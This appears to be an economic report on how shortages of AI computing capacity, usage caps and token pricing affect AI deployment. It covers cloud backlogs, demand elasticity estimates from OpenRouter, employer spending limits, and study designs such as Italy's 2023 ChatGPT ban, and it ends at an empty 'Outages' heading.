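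### What cloud companies report

Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its commercial customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of services that it had yet to deliver, 84% more than a year earlier. The contracts ran for an average of 2.3 years, and Microsoft expected only about 30% of the revenue within twelve months. This backlog does not measure how many customers are waiting for chips, because a customer who signs a three-year contract adds to it even if the service starts the next day.

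OpenAI accounted for much of the increase in Microsoft's backlog of orders. The backlog from other customers grew by 25%, slightly less than Microsoft's cloud revenue, which grew by 27%.

Microsoft's statements about its capacity are better evidence. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply and gave no date for when this might change, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm. Officials said new capacity was "immediately monetized". In October 2025, CIO Dive reported, Hood had said that Azure, the company's cloud computing service, was short of capacity and that revenue "could be higher". Azure's sales were growing fast, so Microsoft had less reason to blame supply than a company with disappointing sales would.

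Azure's growth rose from 42% to 48% in the September quarter, after Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter. Google's cloud revenue doubled over the year to $30.7 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). The analyst Dan Ives wrote of Microsoft's results that "the capacity landed and demand filled it," as quoted in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*. Sales would be expected to grow faster when data centres open if a lack of capacity had been holding them back, though Azure also sells ordinary computing and storage.

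Microsoft's commercial bookings fell by 12% in the September quarter and its backlog stayed flat at $677 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). One quarter's fall doesn't show that demand is fading, because a single very large contract can distort the comparison. But if bookings kept falling while new data centres opened, the shortage would probably end.

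Forecasts of when supply will catch up with demand have a poor record. In July 2025 Hood expected Microsoft's supply problems to ease during the financial year that ended in June 2026. Three months later she withdrew the forecast and said, "We know we're behind," according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Tunguz reports that Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029, but that forecast covers a much longer period than the one Hood withdrew.

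### Why new capacity takes years

Epoch AI estimated in an earlier analysis that AI companies must wait longer for more computing power when the investment is larger, because larger projects run into shortages further up the supply chain.

| What the company has to do | Investment at which this becomes the main limit | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
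| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Chip factories need specialised machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Companies can sometimes work faster. Musk's AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though Epoch considers that exceptional.

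Installation now accounts for less of the delay in adding capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, used to take about three months to start earning money from hardware it had received, and cut that to a few weeks during 2025. Microsoft nearly halved the time it takes to put new chips to work in its largest regions. The longer waits are for the chips themselves, memory and power, before installation begins.

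The memory shortage became a more serious problem in 2026. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) lists memory and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, as growing bottlenecks. Microsoft said higher component prices had added to its $41 billion of investment in the June quarter. The shortage also affects people who don't use AI. The Daily Upside links it to higher prices for computers and game consoles, and Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in the September quarter.

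Shortages of buildings and electricity may soon limit AI computing capacity as much as shortages of chips. S&P Global's researchers estimate that the world needs more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the AI servers that manufacturers are likely to ship. Microsoft alone would need 15 years to add that much at a gigawatt a quarter. SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. If it succeeds, forecasts of a long shortage will be much less convincing, but most companies need two or three years to build even one very large site.

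An AI company can avoid some of these delays by renting chips that already exist, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it took over the first Colossus data centre. Such deals don't add to the world's supply, and they only work while others have chips to give up. Epoch gives the example of two leading companies that hold 20% of the world's computing power. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's supply.

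### The risk of building too much

A company that orders a data centre today has to guess what demand will be when it opens. If the project takes two years and the company expects demand to grow tenfold a year, it will build 100 times today's capacity. If demand grows only fivefold a year, the company will need just 25 times today's capacity, and three-quarters of what it has built will stand idle. If it expects fivefold growth and demand grows tenfold, it will meet only a quarter of demand. Long lead times make both shortages and gluts more likely, and one can quickly follow the other.

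Investment is already too large to keep growing at its current rate for long. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, nearly 1% of world output. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction, and Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in during the September quarter. If investors stop supporting this spending, construction could slow while customers still want more capacity.

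Contracts can pass some of the risk to customers. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% in early 2026 and extended its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. SpaceX has less protection because after early 2027 Anthropic can cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was due to pay it $3.1 billion a month from December.

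Customers would gain from a glut at first, because owners of idle chips would cut rents and AI companies could loosen their usage limits. Builders that had lost money would then order less. If demand kept growing, capacity could run short again within a year or two, before new orders produced a working data centre.

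## What buyers do when prices rise or limits bind

A shortage of compute slows deployment only if customers respond by using less AI. They can instead pay more, or move their work to a cheaper model or provider. When large employers received the bills for AI agents in 2026, many limited what their staff could spend.

### From seats to tokens

Until recently, many companies bought AI by the seat, at a fixed monthly fee for each employee. Anthropic has moved its enterprise customers from seat licences to usage-based billing. Mousavizadeh and Ayles predicted in *AI inflation spike* that the change would expose which banks had built wasteful tools.

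With seat licences, an extra task costs the employer nothing. Suppose a bank pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 employees, or $100,000 in total. In a typical month 700 of them use $15 worth of tokens, 250 use $150 and 50 use $1,500. If the provider starts charging by the token, the monthly bill rises to

700 × $15 + 250 × $150 + 50 × $1,500 = $123,000.

The bill is only 23% higher, but 50 people now account for 61% of it. A cap of $500 a month per employee would save the bank $50,000, all from those 50 people.

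Usage-based billing gives employers a reason to economise, but employees have none because they still pay nothing. Employers can give them one, for example by setting a spending cap.

Bills rose mainly because agents used more tokens. List prices for the newest models have recently fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost 20% less than the models they replaced (Willison, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that agents had tripled companies' AI bills even as token prices fell sharply. One company's monthly spending tripled to more than $15 million, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*.

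### How employers responded

Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months. In June 2026 it limited each employee to $1,500 in tokens a month, according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*. Most people use less than that. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers with no limit averaged $856 a month on Claude Code in April. But Constantin reports that the firms most enthusiastic about AI spend $7,500 per employee per month, and Uber's cap would cut spending at such a firm by at least 80%. The cap probably ended some use by Uber's heaviest users.

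In May, Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Anthropic's Claude Code and steering its engineers to a coding tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft And Uber AI Bills Mount*. It had given them access to Claude Code six months earlier. An engineer who does the same work with GitHub's tool uses about as much AI as before, although Anthropic loses a sale. In August, Microsoft advised staff against "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, but set no formal cap.

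Other employers restricted the choice of models. 404 Media reported on leaks from companies including Amazon, Adobe, Atlassian and Citi that described efforts to limit AI costs. Managers pleaded with staff to use less powerful models, and some companies cut off access to certain models. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude. These measures shift work to weaker models and stop only the work those models can't do.

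Accenture's limit looks much stricter than Uber's, but teams and projects can exceed it by paying from their own budgets. According to TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (2026), the consulting firm's central budget covered only $29 of Claude use per worker per month from the start of October, while some workers had been using as much as $1,000. A firm cap would have cut those workers' use by up to 97%, but TechRadar describes the $29 as a soft limit. Many heavy users were also asking for Premium accounts, which allow $250 a week, or slightly more than $1,000 a month. The workers most likely to lose use are those without a project budget or a strong case for a Premium account.

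Apple had already cut some engineers' daily AI allowances from $300 to $200 by the autumn and planned to cut them further to $100, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources. Many Apple employees reportedly weren't using their full allowance, so the cuts may have freed money set aside for AI more than they reduced its use. Apple also told some teams to use cheaper models or run models locally, which would move some of the work to those models. Apple did not respond to ITPro's request for comment.

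| Employer | Change | Likely main effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month per person from June 2026 | Some use lost among the heaviest users |
| Microsoft | Most direct Claude Code licences cancelled from May 2026 | Use redirected to its own tool |
| Companies in 404 Media's leaks | Some models withdrawn, weaker ones encouraged | Mostly redirected, with some lost |
| Accenture | $29 a month of central funding from October 2026 | Partly moved to other budgets, partly lost |
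| Apple | $300 a day cut to $200 for some engineers | None for many staff |

The last column is a judgement based on how each measure is designed. The reports on Uber, Accenture and Apple give the size of the limits but no token counts from before and after the limits took effect.

Surveys disagree about how many organisations have cut back. A report by Cloudera, a data-software company, suggested that nine in ten had reduced their AI use because of token costs, according to ITPro. In McKinsey's survey, operating costs held back only one in five. Cloudera's figure might include companies that trimmed one team's budget while their total use kept growing.

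### Elasticity and the Jevons effect

Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity used for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

Q = A · p^(−e),

where Q is the number of tokens used, p is the price of a token, A is the size of the market and e is the elasticity, written as a positive number. Total spending is price times quantity, or A · p^(1−e).

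| Elasticity (e) | Use after a 20% price rise | Spending after a 20% price rise | Use after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −9% | +10% | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | −17% | no change | +100% | no change |
| 1.5 | −24% | −9% | +183% | +41% |

When the elasticity is above one, a fall in price raises total spending. This is the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

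If providers charge what the computing costs them, customers' total spending rises and falls with the computing they use, so a price cut that raises total spending also worsens a shortage of computing. Suppose a new method halves the computing needed for each token, and the price halves with it. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers use 41% more tokens but 29% less computing, which eases the shortage. With an elasticity of 1.5, they use 41% more computing, which worsens it.

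A provider can also halve its price by giving up profit. Each token still needs the same amount of computing, so any increase in use adds to the shortage, whatever the elasticity. A price cut increases deployment in every row of the table, whether or not it eases the shortage.

The elasticity formula can't describe a move from seat licences to usage-based billing, because an extra token costs nothing under a seat licence and no percentage increase turns zero into a positive price. The companies that capped spending in 2026 were often reacting to this kind of change, so an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes may not predict their response well.

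### Why dearer models can seem to attract more use

Most of the public evidence on elasticity comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. According to Nagle and Yue (2025), it accounts for just under 1% of the inference market. Its customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, who can switch models easily and probably respond to prices more quickly than a large bank would.

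In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. They compared each model's total use with the price customers actually paid per token, after discounts for cached text. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use on average, and they concluded that demand was relatively insensitive to price.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because models differ in quality as well as price. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro and was used roughly 8,000 times as much. Claude was a much more capable model, so the difference in use doesn't imply that IBM could win customers by charging more.

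Differences in quality between models can hide most of the effect of price on use. Suppose the true elasticity is one, so a price 10% higher would by itself reduce use by about 10%, but models costing 10% more are good enough to attract about 9.4% more use at any given price. A comparison across models would then show only 0.6% less use for models costing 10% more, as Aubakirova and colleagues found, even though customers' true sensitivity to price was about 17 times as large.

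Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not try to establish cause and effect. They see some evidence of the Jevons effect in cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose use soared. If their estimate is right, the effect can't hold across the whole market, because at an elasticity of 0.06, halving the price would cut spending by 48%. They suggest that firms with critical work will pay almost anything while hobbyists are very sensitive to price. This is plausible, but they can't establish it from their flat line. The data exclude models that companies run on their own machines and customers who bring their own accounts with a provider. All five authors work for OpenRouter or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

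### Comparing sellers of the same model

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a way to hold quality constant. Many companies sell access to the same open model on OpenRouter, often at different prices, so customers who choose between them are choosing between copies of one model. With daily data on these sellers, they estimated

log(Q) = −e · log(p) + controls + M + S,

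where Q is the number of tokens a seller processes for a model in a day and p is its price for the text that the model reads. The controls are the seller's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. M is a separate term for each model on each day, which absorbs anything that affects all its sellers alike, such as the release of a rival. S is a term for each pairing of model and seller, which absorbs lasting differences between sellers.

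| What the estimate holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on each day, and each seller of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimated elasticity nearly doubles when the comparison is between products of similar quality, which confirms that quality differences had obscured part of the response to price. The 95% interval around the last figure runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one.

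The figure measures how customers move between sellers and shows little about whether they give up AI. The term M removes every change in the model's total use, leaving only how each day's traffic divides among the companies selling it. Demirer and colleagues accept that the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than 1.11, and conclude that the Jevons effect probably doesn't operate in the short run.

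Suppose one of several similar sellers raises its price by 10% and loses 11% of its tokens, and three-quarters of the lost work goes to its rivals. The other quarter, about 3% of the seller's original tokens, is work that customers gave up. If every seller raised its price by 10%, customers would gain nothing by switching, so total use would fall by about 3%, which is an elasticity of about 0.3 for the whole market. The three-quarters figure is invented, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

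Some of the measured response came from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when customers let it choose the seller. A seller might also raise its price on days when demand surges, which would make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. The estimates cover only open models, because closed models rarely have sellers competing on price. However, closed models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

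Estimates based on daily price changes also miss slower decisions. A firm that learns tokens are 10% cheaper won't build a new product the next day, but it may do so within a year. Demirer and colleagues say the Jevons effect could still operate over longer periods, and point to the huge growth in use as prices fell. But better models also contributed to that growth, so it isn't conclusive evidence of the effect.

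### What happened when OpenAI cut its prices

A large discount in 2026 shows more clearly how developers respond to price. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers got 50% off GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of OpenAI's cheaper models. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered its own prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The total discount was therefore 60% on Terra and 90% on Luna for most of the period. The price of Sol, the most powerful version, stayed the same.

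OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that after the discount, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna 13.8-fold compared with the weeks before. Use of Sol, which was not yet discounted, rose by only 11%, so a general surge of interest in OpenAI's models can't explain the jumps. Use of Sol also jumped when it got a 50% discount on 17 August.

OpenRouter's figures imply that spending rose as well. If customers used 5.6 times as many tokens at 40% of the price, they spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra (5.6 × 0.4). For Luna the figure is about 1.4 times (13.8 × 0.1). The corresponding elasticities are

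ln 5.6 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.9 for Terra and ln 13.8 / ln 10 ≈ 1.1 for Luna.

These figures are rough, because the discounts were smaller for the first three days. All three models had also come out on 9 July, so use of the cheaper ones in the earlier weeks may understate how much customers would have used them once they knew them.

Customers may have moved work to Terra from other models, so an elasticity above one for Terra doesn't mean that total spending on AI rose. OpenRouter argues that customers moved work mostly from OpenAI's rivals. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' share fell by 5.3 percentage points.

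A falling share is weak evidence of switching, however, because a share can fall when total use grows. If customers had added new work for Terra and Luna without moving any from other models, competitors' share would still have fallen by about 6.6 points. Use of competitors' models rose slightly during the discount. OpenAI's other models lost a much larger proportion of their share, about 1.9 of 6.4 points, so customers may have switched more within OpenAI's range than OpenRouter concluded.

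OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total use on the site grew by no more than about 15%. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the discount. The jump in Luna's use is therefore much stronger evidence that customers switched between models than that they used more AI overall.

When the 50% discount ended, the price customers paid for Terra and Luna doubled, although OpenAI's own price cuts remained. In the next six days, only 32% of the customers who had tried either model used one of them again. Yet the two models processed 38% more tokens a day than during the discount, because most small users left while a minority of large ones used more. Six days is too short to show a lasting effect. Use may also have been climbing throughout the discount, in which case the average for that period hides any drop when the price doubled.

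### How readily customers switch

Outside such promotions, firms seem slower to change provider. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms buying models through Microsoft's Azure. In mid-2025, about half of these firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one on OpenRouter and barely affected use of Google's and OpenAI's models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that a workshop of economists reached a similar view.

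Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens even though they cost roughly six times as much as open ones. This is consistent with Newman's observation that cheap Chinese services gain little market share.

Price may have become more important since then. YipitData reported that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell by about 15% in the first quarter of 2026, as customers moved quickly to cheaper models. Axios reported in July that AI companies' customers had recently seemed much more interested in price.

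Buyers can switch models most easily when their work doesn't need the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of ability, while the best model scored more than 0.7. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. A translation service that pays $0.17 per million input tokens loses little if the newest models become more expensive.

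When a given level of AI ability gets cheaper, buyers don't necessarily save the money. On OpenRouter, the median capability score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average input price stayed near $1 per million tokens. Customers mostly used the falling price of ability to get better models. When budgets tighten, they can switch to last year's models, which lowers quality somewhat but may not reduce how much AI they use.

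### Whether caps remove waste or useful work

Some of the AI use that employers cut in 2026 had little value. A year earlier, according to Constantin, some firms had leaderboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Employees could climb these rankings by running agents on pointless tasks, so the rankings were part of the reason token counts were high. Amazon has since scrapped its leaderboard. It told engineers, ITPro reported, that if AI didn't help with their work, this was "a finding, not a failing". In June, Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks such as turning PDFs into slides.

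Spending caps can cut useful work as well as waste. Suppose one engineer spends $3,000 a month on agents that save the company $9,000 of work, and a colleague spends $1,600 mostly to stay near the top of a leaderboard. A cap of $1,500 halves the first engineer's spending but cuts the second's by only $100. Each will probably give up their least useful tasks first, but the first engineer's least useful task may be worth more than the second's most useful one, and the cap doesn't account for that difference.

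To do better, a company has to know what its spending achieves, and VentureBeat's survey suggests that few do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending per pull request rose steeply, which suggests that the later tokens were worth less than the early ones. They could still have been worth their price, since an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than the tokens used on most pull requests.

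Exceptions to usage limits let valuable work continue when a company can't measure its value. Apple's staff can reportedly ask their managers for more tokens, and Accenture's can charge extra usage to a project. In both cases, someone close to the work judges whether it justifies the expense. These exceptions work best for tasks with an obvious purpose, such as a product for a paying client, and worst for experiments whose value nobody knows in advance. An employee who wants another $40 to try an idea may decide it isn't worth asking.

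### Who loses most

Engineers who run agents all day are the most likely to reach a cap, but they tend to have the best case for an exception. Staff in other departments may face tighter limits. ITPro, citing TechCrunch, reported that Apple was considering cutting the daily limit for employees outside engineering from $100 to $25. Under that limit, an analyst who spends $40 a day on agents would lose more than a third of that use, while an engineer who spends $80 would lose nothing.

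Firms that haven't started using AI are less exposed to token prices, because much of their cost comes from getting started. Economists at a workshop described by MIT FutureTech thought that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. Suppose a project costs $200,000 to set up and $2,000 a month in tokens. Over three years it costs $272,000, and a 20% rise in token prices adds about 5%. Now suppose a project built around agents costs $20,000 to set up and $20,000 a month in tokens. It costs $740,000 over the same period, and the same price rise adds more than 19%. Firms with projects like the first would rarely cancel them over the increase, but those with projects like the second would have good reason to look for a cheaper model.

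## How the effect could be measured

Suppose a shortage leaves customers using 70 units of AI in a month when they would otherwise have used 100. The loss is 30%, but how long a delay it represents depends on how fast use was growing. Let U be actual use and U* the use there would have been without the constraint. If unconstrained use grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in months is

delay = 12 · ln(U*/U) / ln(g).

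This is the time since unconstrained use would have passed today's actual level.

| Shortfall | Delay if use grows tenfold a year | Fourfold | Twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 30% | 1.9 months | 3.1 months | 6.2 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |

The tenfold column matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth in tokens, though the true g could be higher or lower. Adoption grows much more slowly than tokens. The share of American firms using AI rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a 30% shortfall in adoption would mean a delay of about nine months. The formula assumes steady growth, so it works badly once adoption nears its ceiling.

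### A one-time shortfall and a cap on growth

A shortage can lower use once and then leave its growth alone. Customers in the first example would stay 30% below the unconstrained level and 1.9 months behind it. A shortage can also limit growth itself. If demand grows tenfold a year but capacity grows only 3.4-fold, then once capacity binds, a tenfold rise in use takes

ln 10 / ln 3.4 ≈ 1.9 years

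instead of one. Use falls another 5.6 months behind with every year that passes.

| Time since the constraint began | One-time shortfall of 30% | Growth capped at 3.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% lost, 1.9 months behind | 42% lost, 2.8 months behind |
| 1 year | 30% lost, 1.9 months behind | 66% lost, 5.6 months behind |
| 2 years | 30% lost, 1.9 months behind | 88% lost, 11.2 months behind |

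After four months, a cap on growth would also have reduced use by 30%, so researchers would need to measure the shortfall at least twice to tell the two effects apart. The 3.4-fold figure leaves out gains from more efficient models, which could keep the gap from widening.

### Use that leaves no record

A provider can count the tokens it served, but not the work customers would have done without a usage limit. For example, a programmer who reaches the limit may drop a task without trying to send another message.

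When a subscription has a usage limit, the provider can't observe how much more a subscriber would have used without it. Suppose 80 of 100 subscribers use an average of 40 units a week and the other 20 stop at a limit of 100. The provider records average use of 52 units, however much those 20 would have used without the limit. If they would have used 150 units each, the average would have been 62, so the limit reduced use by 16%. If they would have used 300 each, the average would have been 92, and the reduction was 43%.

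Refused requests are the most direct sign of lost use, but counting them can overstate or understate the loss. An agent that retries every minute can produce hundreds of refusals for one job, while a person who knows their allowance has run out produces none. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (Wong, 2026) adds that providers must separate customers' decisions from technical faults. If a timeout prevents an offer of extra use from appearing, recording the offer as declined would make customers seem less willing to pay than they are.

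A limit should also cause users to bunch just below it. Suppose a provider sorts 10,000 subscribers by how much of their allowance they used in a week. It finds about 300 people in each five-point band between 70% and 95%, and 900 between 95% and 100%. If extending the pattern from the lower bands would put 250 people in the last one, the limit is probably holding back about 650. According to Saini, Anthropic warns subscribers as they approach their limits, so some people may stop earlier and the bunching may begin further below the limit. A provider can use bunching to estimate how many people a limit affects, but it gives little idea of how much more they would have used.

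How soon someone returns after a usage limit resets can help show whether the limit delayed their work. Someone who returns within minutes probably had work waiting, while someone who returns two days later probably didn't, or had already finished the work with another company's model.

Some customers buy extra use at the full rate per token, which shows that it is worth that much to them. Others decline to buy and so use less AI, but that lost use is part of the compute shortage's effect only if scarcity has raised the price.

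Diaries could record tasks that people never attempted, which no provider can log. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study how knowledge workers experienced going without language models.

Wong suggests three ways to estimate what a cap on answer length cuts off. A provider can randomly assign different caps to customers. It can also rerun a small sample of requests with a longer cap, if customers consent, or fit a statistical model that treats the full length of each cut-off answer as unknown but greater than the cap. Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions. It would also work for weekly allowances, whereas a provider can't rerun a customer's week of use with a larger allowance.

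### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When a provider has not run an experiment, researchers can look for an event that removed access for some people but not others. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian authorities objected to its handling of personal data. It restored access four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses the block to estimate how much ChatGPT helped programmers.

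They collected the public activity of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. They then matched Italian users with French and Portuguese ones who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. Their model is roughly

log E(y) = β₁ · Italy · Ban + β₂ · Italy · After + c · W + user + week,

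where E(y) is the expected number of code changes, pull requests and new projects from one person in a week. "Italy · Ban" is 1 for Italian users during the ban and 0 otherwise, and "Italy · After" does the same for the weeks after it. W is the number of working days, which matters because the ban ran over Easter. The user term absorbs lasting differences between people, and the week term absorbs anything that affected all three countries at once.

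During the ban, Italians produced 6.4% less than they would have if their output had followed the same course as the comparison group's. After the ban, their output was 0.7% below that level, which is close to normal. If they had postponed the missing work and caught up within four weeks, their output would have risen to about 6.4% above normal. The margin of error is small enough to make that unlikely, so most of the missing work was either lost or delayed by more than four weeks.

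Before relying on such a comparison, researchers check whether the groups were already diverging. Bonabi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any week before the ban. But Italian output, relative to the comparison group, was 6% to 7% higher in the two earliest weeks than just before the ban. Those gaps are as large as the estimated effect, so the check is only limited evidence that the groups were following the same trend.

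They also looked for signs that Italians had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not cover. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it did not. Switching would produce this pattern, but the difference is within the margin of error. They repeated the analysis for the first week alone to allow for people who evaded the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. The results were similar, but this is a weak check because anyone can install a VPN within minutes.

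Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found no overall effect on output. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban began and the four after. They recorded only whether a person produced anything on a given day, so a programmer who wrote half as much every day would not have affected the measure. Their results rule out a fall of more than about 4% in the share of days with any output. They also found a jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, another way to hide one's location.

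The two studies also disagree about which users were harmed. Bonabi and colleagues found a 15.2% fall among the newest quarter of users, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users produced more. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues cite launch dates showing that neither had been released in Europe yet.

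*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of a 2024 study, reported a far larger effect. It examined about 8,000 professional users hour by hour and reported that their output fell by around 50% for two working days after a ban, then recovered. Because the estimates depend this much on the sample and the measure, researchers studying usage limits should choose both before they see the results. They could also copy a test from the 2024 version, which repeated the analysis for dates when no ban took effect. An effect on those dates would have suggested a fault in the method.

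All these studies measure output rather than use, so they can miss changes in deployment. For example, an Italian who lost access to ChatGPT but wrote as much code as before would show no change in output.

### The limit changes of May and September 2026

Researchers can compare heavy users with lighter ones, but not one country with another, because Anthropic changed its limits everywhere at once. In September, weekly allowances for Claude Code fell by a sixth from their summer level. A subscriber who had been using less than five-sixths of the summer allowance could carry on as before, while one who had been using all of it had to cut back, pay more or switch to another service.

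In an invented study, the activity of the capped users falls from 100 before the change to 88 after it, while that of the others falls from 100 to 97. The 3-point fall among the others is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the effect of the cut is

(100 − 88) − (100 − 97) = 9 points.

If 5 of those points move to a rival, the market-wide loss is 4 points. The capped users' total use is then about 4% below the 97 it would have been without the cut. That is a delay of about a week if their use would otherwise grow tenfold a year, or about three weeks if it would double. If the capped users account for 40% of all use, the loss across all users is less than 2%. The loss could be larger if the rival is also short of capacity, because the new arrivals would then displace some of its existing customers.

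The example's estimate of 9 points is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cut. But heavy users may have been expanding their use of agents faster than everyone else. If their activity would have risen to 103 without the cut, the effect was 15 points, not 9.

How researchers choose the groups can also create a false effect. Some people use a whole week's allowance only because they have a deadline, and will use less the following week whatever the limit. Researchers could reduce this problem by grouping users by their activity in June, then comparing August with late September. They would have to leave out early September because Anthropic announced the cut on 29 August, and some customers may have hurried to finish work before it took effect on 14 September.

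Anthropic raised its five-hour and weekly limits in May, which allows a more direct test of whether they had been restricting use. But it raised them within days of each other, so their separate effects would be hard to measure. It also gained a large data centre that month, and if the service became faster, customers might have used it more even under the old limits. Enterprise customers who pay by the token would be a useful comparison group, because they would benefit from a faster service but not from higher subscription limits.

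Researchers can have more confidence in an effect that appears after several events. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) estimated effects separately for a price cut in March 2023 and for a series of later model releases, to check that no single event produced the result. If Anthropic's limits held people back, the same heavy users should have done more after May and less after September.

New models and promotions make any single date hard to interpret. A better model released in the same week may attract heavy users more than light ones, which would distort the comparison. OpenRouter's discounts on OpenAI's models ran until mid-August, so some Anthropic customers may have been trying those models during the "before" period. A new model may also use more tokens for the same job, so token counts could rise without more work getting done.

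A random experiment would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could raise the weekly limit for some subscribers, chosen by lot, and compare them with the rest. To detect a difference of d between two groups, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

n = 16 · (s/d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their use. If s is twice the average and d is 4% of it, each group needs 40,000 people. A large provider could easily find that many, but outside researchers probably couldn't.

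When capacity is full, even a randomised experiment can overstate the effect of raising everyone's limit, because subscribers with a higher limit would take computing power from the others and widen the gap between the groups. Wong recommends switching the rules back and forth for whole blocks of use, such as one organisation or one pool of servers for a day. Weekly limits would require longer periods, and some customers would save their work for the weeks with higher limits.

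In June 2026, a fault showed some Claude Code subscribers the wrong weekly limit. If it affected accounts at random, it could take the place of an experiment, and Anthropic already has data on what people do when they wrongly lose access.

### Staggered moves to usage-based billing

Some companies moved from seat licences to usage-based billing earlier than others, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. For the comparison to be fair, the timing of the switch has to be unrelated to how much a company uses AI. A company with light users may ask to switch early to save money, while one with heavy users may put it off. Contract renewal dates would be a better basis for the comparison if the provider switched each company when its old contract ran out.

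Companies that have already switched are a poor comparison for companies that switch later, because they may still be adjusting. Suppose company A switches in January and its use falls by 10 points a quarter for the rest of the year. Company B switches in April and its use falls by 10 points in the next three months. Comparing B with A over those months would show no effect, because use fell equally at both. Comparing B with company C, which hasn't switched and whose use stays level, would show the correct effect of 10 points.

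### Outages

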